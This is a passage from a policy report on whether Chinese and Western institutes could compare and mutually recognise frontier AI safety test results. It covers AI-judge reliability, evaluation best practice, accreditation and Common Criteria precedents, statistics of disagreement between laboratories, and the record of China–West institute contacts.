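Some tests, such as hacking puzzles, have a definite answer, but others need someone to judge the response, such as whether a model replied acceptably to a fraudster. Testers increasingly use another AI model as the judge because it is cheap and fast. In the multilingual round, the AI judge disagreed with people on 10.6 per cent of responses in Mandarin and 18.9 per cent in Japanese. It often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

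The judges disagreed with people more often when scoring agents, although the two rounds used different models and tasks. The better of the two judges differed from people in 15 to 36 per cent of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The judges were usually more lenient than people, but in Mandarin both were stricter. A correction that worked in English would therefore have made the Mandarin scores less accurate.

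Human raters also disagreed with one another. When a model repeated a password that was already in the prompt, the Mandarin rater counted it as a successful attack and the English rater didn't. In the agent round, raters couldn't always agree whether sending personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name was harmful, a question that more careful technical work can't settle.

Counting also varied within the agent report. Canada's chapter gives the larger model's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent, and South Korea's gives it as 59.53 per cent. The main exercise had only one English run of that model, so the difference presumably comes from how people labelled or counted the same answers. The mismatch is larger for Mandarin. The overall results put disagreement between the weaker judge and people at no more than 41 per cent in any language, while the Australian chapter reports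 45 per cent for fraud and 65 per cent for data leaks. The Australian figures seem to include answers that people found impossible to assess, which the overall figures leave out.

### What an outside laboratory could adopt

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to turn these lessons into common practice. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, sets out eight points of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. It also lists five open questions, including how much evaluators should disclose. The network's *Best Practice*, from July 2026, gives more detailed guidance. It is public and meant for independent evaluators inside and outside the network, so a laboratory in Shanghai could follow it without permission.

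Its most useful distinction is between producing answers and scoring them. Laboratories should always score answers with the same criteria and the same judges, but how they prompt the model can vary with the purpose of the test. If the aim is to measure a model's best performance, identical instructions may be unfair to a model that responds better to different ones. A Chinese and a British laboratory could therefore each tune the prompts for its own country's models and still compare results, if they used the same scoring.

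The network also recommends ways to avoid fooling oneself:

- Testers should divide the questions before they begin. They use a few to explore and typically 70 to 80 per cent to tune the set-up, and keep the rest for the final score.
- If an AI model does the scoring, they should check a representative sample of its verdicts against human judgments.
- They should keep complete logs, both of the tested model's work and of the judge's, along with the model version, the settings and the exact version of the test code.
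- They should report whether safeguards were on or off, and how uncertain the result is.

The network warns that the same model can perform differently depending on who hosts it, because a host may compress the model to save money, reduce the amount of text it can handle or configure it wrongly. This is especially relevant to Chinese open-weight models. A tester in Beijing using Moonshot's own servers and one in London running a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 might in effect be testing two different models. The network advises testers to compare a small trial run with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap before going further.

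The guidance is written mainly for question-and-answer tests, which leaves a large gap in its coverage of frontier testing. For agents, it refers readers to other publications, although many of the same practices apply. It also leaves out attempts to break safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person. These omissions include The Last Ones and the biology trials on which companies base their thresholds. UK AISI says the members will give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

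### The same test between rivals

Friendly institutes got different scores in the joint tests, but the evidence on whether rivals could get matching scores is mixed. In the hacking strand, the institutes mostly changed the settings on purpose, one at a time, so their results show what can change a score rather than how often two careful laboratories disagree. A statistical analysis of all the hacking runs found no significant effect from changing the instructions or removing a single tool. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and two governments could agree on one in advance.

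When British and Australian testers get different scores, they look for a bug. If the testers were in Beijing and Washington, each side might suspect the other of arranging the result, and the exercises show how easily it could. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of hacking puzzles at a low temperature, and the two governments have agreed to restrict any model that solves half. A fall of 39 per cent, like the one on InterCode, would bring the score down to about 37 per cent. A laboratory that wanted to protect its country's model could choose the higher temperature, report it honestly and call it reasonable.

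Agreeing on the settings beforehand would deal with the crudest version of this problem, but not with broken files or blocked downloads, which the institutes found by reading logs of what the models had done. Partners who exchanged only scores would probably have missed them. Internet access is also likely to differ between a laboratory in China and one in Britain, so a puzzle that depends on a download could work in one country and fail in the other. Rivals would have little reason to accept an unwelcome result unless they exchanged logs as well as scores, or at least let each other inspect a sample of the logs.

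Fraud and privacy tasks depend on human judgment, which differed even among institutes that shared written guidelines and discussed the difficult cases. This disagreement strengthens the case for starting with hacking tasks, despite their sensitivity.

The institutes can fairly reply that the tests were meant to find such differences. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the purpose of the agent round as improving the tests, "not ranking models". Soon after the multilingual round, the institutes added a second AI judge, kept the judges' verdicts off the human raters' main scoring sheet and recorded more about the quality of each answer. The July 2026 guidance includes several further lessons, such as checking AI judges' verdicts against people's and watching for faults in the test environment.

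The reply is only partly convincing, because the institutes did not act on every lesson. Vij and colleagues recommended several runs in every language, but the later strand on fraud and data again used only one run in each. Each round also had new models and new tasks, so the results can't establish whether the fixes brought the laboratories' scores closer together. To find out, two institutes would have to repeat an old test under the new guidance.

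A Chinese laboratory could try this now without an agreement between governments. The multilingual prompts and both models' weights are public, and the report includes the scoring criteria. The laboratory could run the Mandarin prompts, have its own native speakers score the answers, and compare the results with Australia's. Vij and colleagues don't say which scores belong to which model, so the laboratory would have to match the two sets without knowing. Even so, the comparison would be the first direct evidence of how far Chinese and Western raters agree on the same answers.

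## How mutual recognition of test results works, and what China has proposed

If a Chinese laboratory reran Australia's Mandarin prompts and got matching scores, Australian officials would have some reason to trust its next report without checking it. Mutual recognition makes such trust routine, usually by having an independent assessor examine the laboratory. Manufacturers have relied on it for decades, and China belongs to the main international arrangement. China has also proposed mutual recognition for AI safety tests, but its proposals so far are only a few phrases long.

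### How a laboratory report crosses a border

Suppose the Shanghai AI Laboratory ran The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, on a Chinese model and wanted British officials to rely on its report. If AI tests worked like tests of ordinary products, the two countries would first have to agree on a method that fixed the model version, token budget, number of attempts and scoring rule. TC260 is writing a standard of this kind for home security cameras. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026) describes requirements in five areas, including network security and personal data, and three levels called basic, enhanced and leading, so a laboratory will know what to check and what each level means.

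Next, an accreditation body would send assessors to Shanghai to check whether the laboratory could run this test competently. They would assess it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, which covers staff skills, equipment, records and the uncertainty of results. Accreditation applies only to named tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure radio emissions couldn't use that accreditation to support a report on hacking.

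British officials would also need a reason to trust the Chinese accreditation body, CNAS. Accreditation bodies address this by examining each other against a further standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Regional groups organise much of this work. In the Asia-Pacific, a committee of the Asia Pacific Accreditation Cooperation (APAC) manages the peer evaluations under procedures set out in APAC (2025). Bodies that pass can sign a recognition arrangement. Hong Kong's accreditation service, HKAS, says in its *FAQ / Information* that its partners in such arrangements treat the reports it endorses as being as technically valid as their own.

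The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) used to run the worldwide arrangement for laboratories, and the International Accreditation Forum ran another for bodies that issue certificates. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both on 1 January 2026 and now operates a single arrangement. Existing accreditations remain valid. ILAC's signatories include CNAS and Western bodies such as the Canadian Association for Laboratory Accreditation, so China and the West already have a working way to check each other's accreditors.

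The mutual recognition arrangement binds accreditation bodies but leaves regulators free to refuse a report, so the British accreditation body UKAS is too optimistic when it sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Canada's industry ministry, ISED, accepts work from countries with which it has no government agreement. Its *List of Recognized Accreditation Bodies for Non-MRA Countries* names two American bodies, A2LA and ANAB, that it trusts to assess laboratories in China. The United States has become less willing to accept such work. In May 2025 its telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, voted to bar test laboratories controlled by companies or governments that it considers a security threat. That September it began to withdraw recognition from several laboratories with Chinese state owners. It did so because of their ownership, so better technical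 work would not have kept their recognition. A Western agency could reject the Shanghai AI Laboratory on the same grounds, whatever accreditation it held.

Frontier AI therefore has the middle of the chain but lacks an agreed test method at one end and a regulator willing to accept a foreign report at the other. Accreditors have started to deal with AI, and APAC (2026) includes AI management systems among the schemes its members cover. But a management certificate, such as one for ISO/IEC 42001, does not replace a test of the model.

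Adding a method may be harder for AI than it was for cameras. Japan's AI Safety Institute warned in April 2026 that ordinary conformity assessment may not keep up with systems that keep changing. ISO/IEC 42007, an international standard on assessing AI systems, is in preparation, but the institute expects it to provide only a framework, so someone will still have to develop specific tests and procedures. The institute wants a system that other countries can recognise, but its plan puts recognition last, after criteria, methods and the bodies to apply them.

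### Common Criteria

Governments already have a system for recognizing one another's computer security certificates, but China has not joined it. The system uses the Common Criteria, a shared set of requirements for checking products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. The maker states what the product should protect against. A laboratory tests those claims using a common manual, and a certification body, often a government agency, reviews the work and issues a certificate. The United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed in 1998 to accept one another's certificates. Many countries have joined since, and India, Malaysia and Turkey now issue certificates that the others accept.

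Each certificate has an assurance level from 1 to 7, which shows how deeply the examiners looked rather than how secure the product is. At level 2 they test the product's functions and search for weaknesses that an attacker with basic skills could exploit. At level 4 they also read part of the source code, and at the highest levels they consider very capable attackers. The arrangement originally covered levels 1 to 4, but in 2014 its members lowered the general limit to level 2. They kept recognition up to level 4 only for products tested against a detailed profile written jointly for that type of product.

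The cap makes sense because two competent laboratories will usually agree on whether a firewall blocks a forbidden connection, but may well disagree on whether a skilled attacker could eventually get through. The second answer depends on who tries and for how long. A joint profile reduces this disagreement by specifying the tests. Some European governments went further and accepted one another's highest-level certificates for smart cards, a field in which their laboratories had worked closely together for years.

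China has adopted the same criteria as a national standard, GB/T 18336, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center tests products against it. But China has not joined the arrangement, so neither it nor the members are committed to accepting each other's certificates. Joining requires the consent of every existing member, which would be hard for Beijing to get at present. An earlier dispute over certification added to the difficulty. In 2008 China announced compulsory certification for 13 types of security product, and foreign companies feared that they would have to reveal source code. After protests, Beijing limited the rule to government purchases.

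Members may also refuse to recognize a certificate if, for instance, the product will protect classified information. The American scheme approves products for national security systems only if they meet profiles it has chosen itself. Each certificate covers one exact version of a product. This is a nuisance for firewall makers, who have to deal with every security patch, but it would be a much bigger problem for frontier AI, where a version only weeks newer can score very differently.

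The Common Criteria worked because the members shared a manual, inspected one another's certification bodies and recognised only results that required little judgment. An AI arrangement could set a similar limit, for example by covering scores on ExploitBench, where an attack either works or fails, but not conclusions about which real companies a model could harm. China's experience also shows that China and the West could use the same test for many years without recognising each other's results.

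### Medicines

Drug regulators instead use common guidelines, and China is a full participant. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), set up in 1990 by regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States, writes guidelines on how to run clinical trials, make medicines and report side effects. China's regulator joined in 2017. New members must apply some basic guidelines before joining, including the one on good clinical practice. In 2018 China published rules for accepting foreign trial data. The criteria include whether a drug might work differently in Chinese patients.

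The guidelines let a company use much of the same evidence in Beijing and Washington, but each regulator still makes its own decision. For example, the Chinese company Innovent and the American company Eli Lilly asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve their drug sintilimab for lung cancer, based on a trial with 397 patients, all in China. In February 2022 the FDA's advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run another trial to show that the results applied to American patients. The FDA then declined to approve the drug.

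One objection was that the trial population did not reflect the variety of American patients. Another was that the trial compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, although American doctors already had a better treatment of the same type. AI testers also have to choose a baseline when they measure how much a model helps a would-be attacker. A Chinese biology trial could follow every agreed rule and still use a baseline that a Western authority considered irrelevant.

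The FDA did accept some Chinese evidence. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, another Chinese cancer drug, for a rare cancer of the nose and throat that is much more common in southern China and South-East Asia. One of the two main trials took place entirely in China, and the other also included patients in Taiwan and Singapore. American patients had few good alternatives, so the choice of comparison treatment mattered less. The FDA still inspected the Chinese factory before approving the drug, after pandemic travel restrictions had delayed the visit.

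The arrangement for medicines lasts because both sides save money on repeated trials and keep the right to refuse. Companies also benefit from planning early. In a 2017 guideline, the ICH advises them to design a trial for several regions from the beginning, with a comparison treatment that makes sense in all of them. Chinese and Western institutes could likewise choose the baseline and the models together before anyone collects data.

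| | Common Criteria | Medicines | Frontier AI between China and the West |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared method | Common requirements and test manual | Guidelines on trials, manufacturing and side effects | Public benchmarks and general advice |
| Check on the testers | Certification bodies assess one another | Regulators inspect trial sites and factories | None designed for frontier tests |
| What a foreign authority accepts | Certificates, up to a limited level | Data, as evidence for its own decision | Nothing by agreement |
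| China's position | Uses the criteria, but has not joined the arrangement | Member since 2017 | Has proposed recognition |

Medicines regulation is probably the better model for the near future. Britain could read a report from Shanghai, ask for the logs and give the findings some weight without promising to accept the conclusions. This would save less work than full recognition, but it would not require the mutual trust that China and the Common Criteria countries lacked.

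### What China has proposed

The Chinese proposals are closer to the Common Criteria, at least in vocabulary. The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025), released at the World AI Conference that July, encourages leading AI countries to take actions such as "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". The plan does not explain what a platform would be. It could be a website where laboratories post results, a list of approved laboratories, or a formal agreement with inspections.

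The phrase appears in point 12, on helping developing countries build AI capacity, alongside joint laboratories, training programmes and shared datasets. Point 10, on safety, calls for a system of risk testing but does not mention recognition. This placement suggests that the drafters may have been thinking of countries with little capacity to test models themselves. A ministry in such a country could accept reports from a Chinese laboratory, but it would have no frontier laboratory of its own whose reports China could accept in return. Accepting the Chinese reports could be useful to the ministry, but it would not bring the Shanghai and London laboratories closer to recognising each other's results.

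A later proposal came from Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and chairs TC260's new working group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, in Zhuhai on 31 March 2026, he called for stronger international cooperation. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* gives his suggestion in English as "exploring mechanisms for mutual international recognition of evaluation results". His laboratory is one of those that would have to earn this recognition, and his working group could write the testing method.

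His vice-chairs come from other organisations that would matter, including CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which already tests products against the Chinese version of the Common Criteria. The group's 89 members include the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, but companies cannot commit their home governments to accept anything.

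Zhou's suggestion of "exploring mechanisms" was a very mild commitment, and it has had little visible effect on the committee's programme. Four days after the meeting, TC260 published six priority areas for 2026, which include agent safety and the grading of AI applications but not mutual recognition. SESEC's account of the meeting, which covers eight proposed standards, five in preparation and two translation projects, does not mention recognition either.

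Chinese testers would need to change some practices before foreigners could recognise their results. CAICT updated its AI Safety Benchmark in February 2026 to cover deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, which Western institutes also test for. But according to Concordia AI, CAICT has usually published its results without naming the models, and a British official can't rely on a score without knowing which model it belongs to. CAICT's testing plans for the first half of 2026 also covered only part of the new benchmark.

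### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's new intergovernmental body could eventually host mutual recognition of test results. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Xi Jinping, at the Asia-Pacific summit in autumn 2025, proposed that the body promote collaboration on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising technical standards and making systems work together among its main functions. Common standards would make it easier for countries to accept each other's test results, but they do not amount to acceptance. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official account of the founding ceremony, mentions cooperation and beneficial, safe and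 fair AI, but not tests.

The organisation's membership matters as much as its mandate. The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, and The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* adds Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, among others. Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and at least four more countries signed on 31 July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). None of these named countries belongs to the international network of safety institutes. If the organisation created a recognition scheme, Chinese test reports might gain acceptance in dozens of countries before any Western institute had agreed to consider them. Two groups of countries could then form, each accepting results only from its own members.

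### Western responses

American officials have responded to the broader Chinese programme rather than to mutual recognition itself. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected all attempts at "centralized control and global governance of AI". The United States later called the UN's scientific panel on AI "a significant overreach". Mutual recognition does not need a central authority, because the accreditation bodies, including American ones, run their arrangement by examining one another. Still, both statements would give little encouragement to an American official who wanted to accept a Chinese report on a frontier model.

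Technical contacts have continued at a lower level. SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the European Committee for Standardization took part in an AI standards forum there in July 2026. In August, a standards committee of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), which includes China and the United States, discussed AI in Dalian. China Daily's *APEC eyes need for standards to cover AI* (2026) quotes the committee's vice-chair, Byung Goo Kang, as saying that the topics China had raised, harmonising standards and good regulatory practice, were important. APEC may be a good place to raise mutual recognition, since its members are used to discussing product tests, but these talks were not a Western response to Zhou.

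### What EU law allows

Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows the EU to authorise foreign assessment bodies, potentially including Chinese laboratories, to do the work of a European *notified body*, an organisation that checks regulated products before sale. The foreign body must meet the same requirements or equivalent ones, and its country must have an agreement with the EU. Under the Act's recitals, the European Commission should pursue such agreements. The EU has agreements on product testing with the United States, Japan and several other countries, but no general one with China.

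Even if the EU and China signed an agreement, the article would not help much with frontier models. Notified bodies check some high-risk AI systems, such as certain biometric systems and AI in medical devices. For most other high-risk uses listed in the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system. General-purpose models come under a separate chapter, under which notified bodies have no role. The developer of a model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it and reduce those risks.

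A Chinese report could still reach the AI Office through the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which asks developers of the riskiest models to bring in qualified external evaluators, with some exceptions. Moonshot could sign the code, hire a Chinese laboratory to test Kimi K3 and submit the findings as part of its own file. The AI Office would judge the quality of the work, much as the FDA judges a foreign trial. This could give a Chinese laboratory and a Western regulator their first practical experience of discussing the same report, though it would be far from mutual recognition.

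Whether Chinese developers would make the effort depends on how much they want European customers. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts open-weight models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

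A company selling paid access to its model in the EU has a clear reason to comply, but one that mainly publishes weights has less reason, because Europeans can download them whether or not the company earns anything from them. Some companies would rather stay out of the EU market. Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, excluded the European Union. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories to the Code of Practice in August 2025.

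Market access also gives Chinese developers more reason to follow European rules than to seek mutual recognition. A Chinese developer that needs an external evaluation can hire a European tester and avoid any argument about whether a Chinese laboratory's results should be accepted. SESEC points out that China's planned mandatory standards for AI agents will affect what European companies can sell there. Each side can therefore require foreign companies to pass its own tests without accepting the other side's results.

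### When two accredited laboratories disagree

Suppose all these obstacles disappeared, and China and Britain agreed on a hacking test. Both will hold back any model that succeeds in at least 50 per cent of attempts. Two laboratories each run the test 100 times on the same model. Laboratory A records 54 successes and Laboratory B records 46. A's government would hold the model back and B's would release it.

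The results do not really conflict. The usual measure of chance variation is the *standard error*, which for a success rate *p* over *n* attempts is √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*). For each laboratory it is about 5 percentage points. The standard error of the gap between them is √(5² + 5²), or about 7 points, so the 8-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors. If the model's true success rate were exactly 50 per cent, two laboratories that made no mistakes would still differ by 8 points or more over a quarter of the time.

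If each laboratory runs 1,000 attempts and the success rates stay the same, the standard error of the gap falls to about 2.2 points. The 8-point gap is then about 3.6 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 2,000 comparisons, so the two laboratories have almost certainly measured different things.

Ordinary laboratories already have a rule for telling these cases apart. In a *proficiency test*, an organiser sends several laboratories the same sample and compares their results. One common score divides the gap between two results by their combined margin of error, with each margin set at about two standard errors. A score above 1 means the results disagree. Comparing A's and B's results gives a score of about 0.6 with 100 attempts each and 1.8 with 1,000. ILAC's arrangement already covers organisers of proficiency tests as well as laboratories. An open-weight model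 would make an unusually good sample, because every laboratory can check that it has an identical copy.

An acceptance rule should therefore account for uncertainty as well as the score. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory that declares a pass or fail to state how it accounted for uncertainty. The two governments might agree to clear a model only if its whole 95 per cent margin of error lies below the threshold. With 100 attempts, a model would need 40 successes or fewer to be cleared. Neither A nor B could clear the model, so both would report that they needed more evidence. The governments would have to decide in advance what happens to the model in the meantime.

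This rule is cautious, so a small test can fail to clear a model whose true success rate is below the threshold. A model with a true rate of 45 per cent would be cleared less than one time in five with 100 attempts, but about nine times in ten with 1,000. A thousand attempts are practical for short puzzles, but on The Last Ones, at 100 million tokens per attempt, they could use up to 100 billion tokens.

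These figures also assume that the attempts are independent. If a laboratory runs ten puzzles ten times each, it learns a lot about those ten puzzles but less about hacking in general, and the true margin of error is wider than the formula gives. An agreement would need to specify the number of different puzzles as well as the total number of attempts.

If A gives the model four times as many tokens as B, or uses a lower temperature, running more attempts will give each laboratory a more precise score for its own settings but will not close the gap between them. The safety institutes' joint tests found several such differences in method, some only after people had read the logs. A and B could start by swapping settings. If A gets 46 per cent with B's settings, the settings explain the gap, and the two governments have to choose which settings the threshold applies to. If A still gets 54 per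 cent, the laboratories should check the copy of the model, the machines and how each of them counts a success.

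## Contacts between Chinese and Western safety institutes

Before two laboratories can exchange settings or read each other's logs, each needs to know whom to contact at the other. The British and American institutes already work together closely enough to have tested Kimi K3 jointly. China's official contact point for foreign institutes is the network CnAISDA. Chinese institutions created it mainly for talks with foreign counterparts, and most of its known contacts since 2025 have been such talks.

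### How CnAISDA came about

The idea of a Chinese safety institute gained public support in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers welcomed it at a conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). In July the Communist Party leadership called for an AI safety supervision system, and some observers expected a state institute to follow. Instead, rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutes of their own, and websites appeared that claimed to represent China's institute, as Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) recount in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. Other countries' institutes were by then planning a formal network and joint tests, and China's part in both remained uncertain, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*

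The answer came in February 2025, at an official side event of the AI summit in Paris. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University introduced CnAISDA as China's counterpart to the safety institutes, and Andrew Yao gave the keynote speech. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
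- three state-backed laboratories: BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry: CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

This broad membership meant that the government did not have to choose among the rivals. Unlike the other members, CCID has little connection with AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent industrial development alongside the safety researchers.

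Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs and CnAISDA's most prominent public advocate, wrote that the network was "established with government support". An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has publicly confirmed this, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* It is less clear which ministry, if any, directs CnAISDA. In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. UK AISI, by comparison, started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff.

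A document that CnAISDA circulated in Paris proposes that safety institutes share best practice, with the UN as the main forum for consultation. It also suggests shared platforms for safety testing, as part of helping developing countries. The English text says scientists and governments should set "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could cause a catastrophe, while the Chinese text calls for early warning of such systems but doesn't mention thresholds. British and Chinese officials could therefore both endorse the document but disagree about whether it requires anyone to set a threshold.

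### Why a network is an awkward partner

UK AISI can sign an agreement, assign its own testers and answer for any leak, whereas CnAISDA would have to find a member to do each of these things. If UK AISI offered to share a private hacking test, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has the skill to run it. But the laboratory also trains its own models, so UK AISI would want an assurance that the tasks would stay out of the training data. An assurance from CnAISDA would mean little unless it could control what the laboratory did.

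CnAISDA's network structure does not in itself rule out cooperation with Western institutes. France and Canada also divided the work of their safety institutes among existing organisations, and both take part in the international network's joint tests. However, CnAISDA seems not to have settled who does the testing and who is responsible for it.

In July 2026 CnAISDA still described itself as a platform for dialogue and cooperation, and Asia Society noted around the same time that the body did not test models. Its members, however, had become more capable. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues of that year's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Paul Triolo argues that foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. He sees a division of labour emerging, with Shanghai building the testing tools and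 Beijing working out which risks to test for.

Official testing has also increased. CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for a first round of 2026 safety assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. By July the authorities had started building a state-led benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of what the benchmark addresses, which differ considerably from the network attacks that UK AISI studies. A foreign institute can now choose from more Chinese testers, but there is still nobody who can make commitments on behalf of all of them.

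### The record of contacts

The table covers direct contacts relevant to safety institutes or their work, including unofficial meetings. Singer and colleagues give no date for the first two, so the table uses the date of their paper.

| Date | Contact | Level | Subject | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-June 2025 | UK AISI approached Chinese organisations | Institute | Not public | Not public |
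| Before mid-June 2025 | Singapore worked with BAAI | Technical | Red teaming of AI systems | Some joint work; details not given |
| February 2025 | CnAISDA's launch in Paris | Experts, at a summit side event | Cooperation between safety institutes | Six Chinese proposals |
| 20 May 2025 | UK-China dialogue in Beijing | Government | AI development and governance | Support for further exchanges |
| July 2025 | World AI Conference in Shanghai | Experts | Global governance, verification, risks from AI agents | Public discussion |
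| Early 2026 | Workshop beside the Munich Security Conference | Track II | Preparing for AI-driven crises | No agreement announced |
| 18 July 2026 | CnAISDA's closed workshop in Shanghai | Experts and some embassy officials | Evaluation, standards, mutual recognition | No agreement announced |

Only the work between Singapore and BAAI clearly involved testing. Singapore is not a Western country, but its institute belongs to the same international network as the British and American ones, and BAAI is a founder of CnAISDA. This work is therefore the closest precedent for a joint test. Singer and colleagues mention it only in passing and do not say whether the partners ran the same tasks or compared scores.

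The UK-China dialogue had the highest official standing of the seven contacts. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* (2025) reports that Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, led a delegation of officials from the planning commission, the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office led officials from the science and technology department, the Cabinet Office, the trade department and the embassy. The parent ministries of two testing bodies, UK AISI (under the British science and technology department) and CAICT (under China's industry ministry), therefore took part, but the account of the delegations mentions neither body.

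The Chinese readout recorded support for the "healthy, safe, and orderly development" of AI, for helping developing countries, and for practical cooperation. Britain had not published a readout when Concordia AI wrote. The British may well have raised frontier safety, which their government has often pursued, but Concordia AI treats this as unconfirmed. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London had called for risk testing and warned that some people in Britain were stretching the idea of national security too far.

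CnAISDA hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety in July 2025, according to Concordia AI. AI Frontiers describes panels of Chinese and foreign experts but does not say that any of the foreigners worked for a safety institute. A test report that the Shanghai AI Laboratory published around the same time was more useful for shared evaluation, because the laboratory had used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. Inspect is free to download, so the laboratory could adopt part of a British method without a meeting.

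The workshop in July 2026 came closest to addressing shared evaluation standards. The Institute for AI International Governance, one of the hosts, reports that more than 70 people attended and discussed evaluation methods, mutual recognition of standards and the role of safety institutes. Attendees included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. All the speakers the institute names were Chinese. Conference delegations can include academics and companies, so the presence of a British delegate doesn't mean that UK AISI attended.

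The Munich workshop was smaller but drew the same sort of people. Concordia AI organised it with two Tsinghua centres, the Carnegie Endowment and two Oxford research groups. Such meetings help people on both sides get to know each other, but none of the hosts could offer a government's tests or results.

### CAISI's position in Washington

Asia Society concluded in mid-2026 that American officials, including CAISI's, had "not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community" at the international summits or elsewhere. That wording does not rule out brief or private contacts. Americans attended CnAISDA's workshop that July, but the hosts do not identify any of them as government officials, so their attendance is weak evidence that official engagement has changed.

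CAISI would have found it hard to build a relationship in any case, because its leadership kept changing. The founding director of its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, resigned soon after President Trump took office in 2025. In April 2026 the White House forced out a new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the administration. The Commerce Department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. AP reported that by November the centre again had no permanent head.

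CAISI's strength is its access to developers. It has voluntary agreements with five, and Asia Society thinks no Chinese body works as closely with Chinese developers. But CAISI also publishes assessments of Chinese models, which Asia Society describes as sometimes politicised, so a Chinese laboratory that shared its methods with CAISI would be helping an agency that publicly assesses its country's products.

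A Chinese partner would also want to know whether CAISI could publish their joint findings. In June 2026 officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while the government carried out that month's executive order on frontier models. CAISI nevertheless published its assessment of Kimi K3, which it had tested with UK AISI in July. The pause may have been short, or it may not have covered Chinese models. Either explanation would reassure a Chinese partner only briefly, because AP found in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

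### Expertise without authority

Asia Society attributes the lack of cooperation to a gap between expertise and authority. To agree on frontier testing and act on the agreement, a government has to test models, judge the security risks, weigh the effects on industry, negotiate abroad and get a decision from its top leaders. Neither government has a single body that does all of this.

In the United States, CAISI has the broadest testing skills but no power over model releases. The National Security Agency has more influence and knows a lot about hacking, but an intelligence agency is an unlikely choice for early talks with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has the president's backing to negotiate, but his department has few staff for this work and little background in AI.

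China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator approves generative AI services before launch but concentrates on information and content. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but cannot direct the ministries that manage AI at home. The Shanghai AI Laboratory can test frontier models, but Triolo found little public evidence that the lab has a legal right to examine unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek.

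Talks can therefore fail if diplomats agree to hold back any model that passes a certain hacking threshold but nobody in the room knows how to measure it, or if testers agree on a measure but no ministry will use it. Asia Society argues that without the right institutions, even leaders who want to cooperate will create "a channel rather than a process", as it believes happened after the two governments' first AI talks in 2024. It does not claim that this problem matters more than mistrust.

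The gap is narrower for nuclear weapons. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting. The agency has both specialist knowledge and a security mandate, though it doesn't decide which models Anthropic may release. Asia Society suggests that biological, radiological and nuclear risks might be easier to discuss with China than hacking, because neither country wants such weapons to spread, while American complaints about Chinese hacking and technology theft make cyber operations sensitive.

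### Whether political will is the real obstacle

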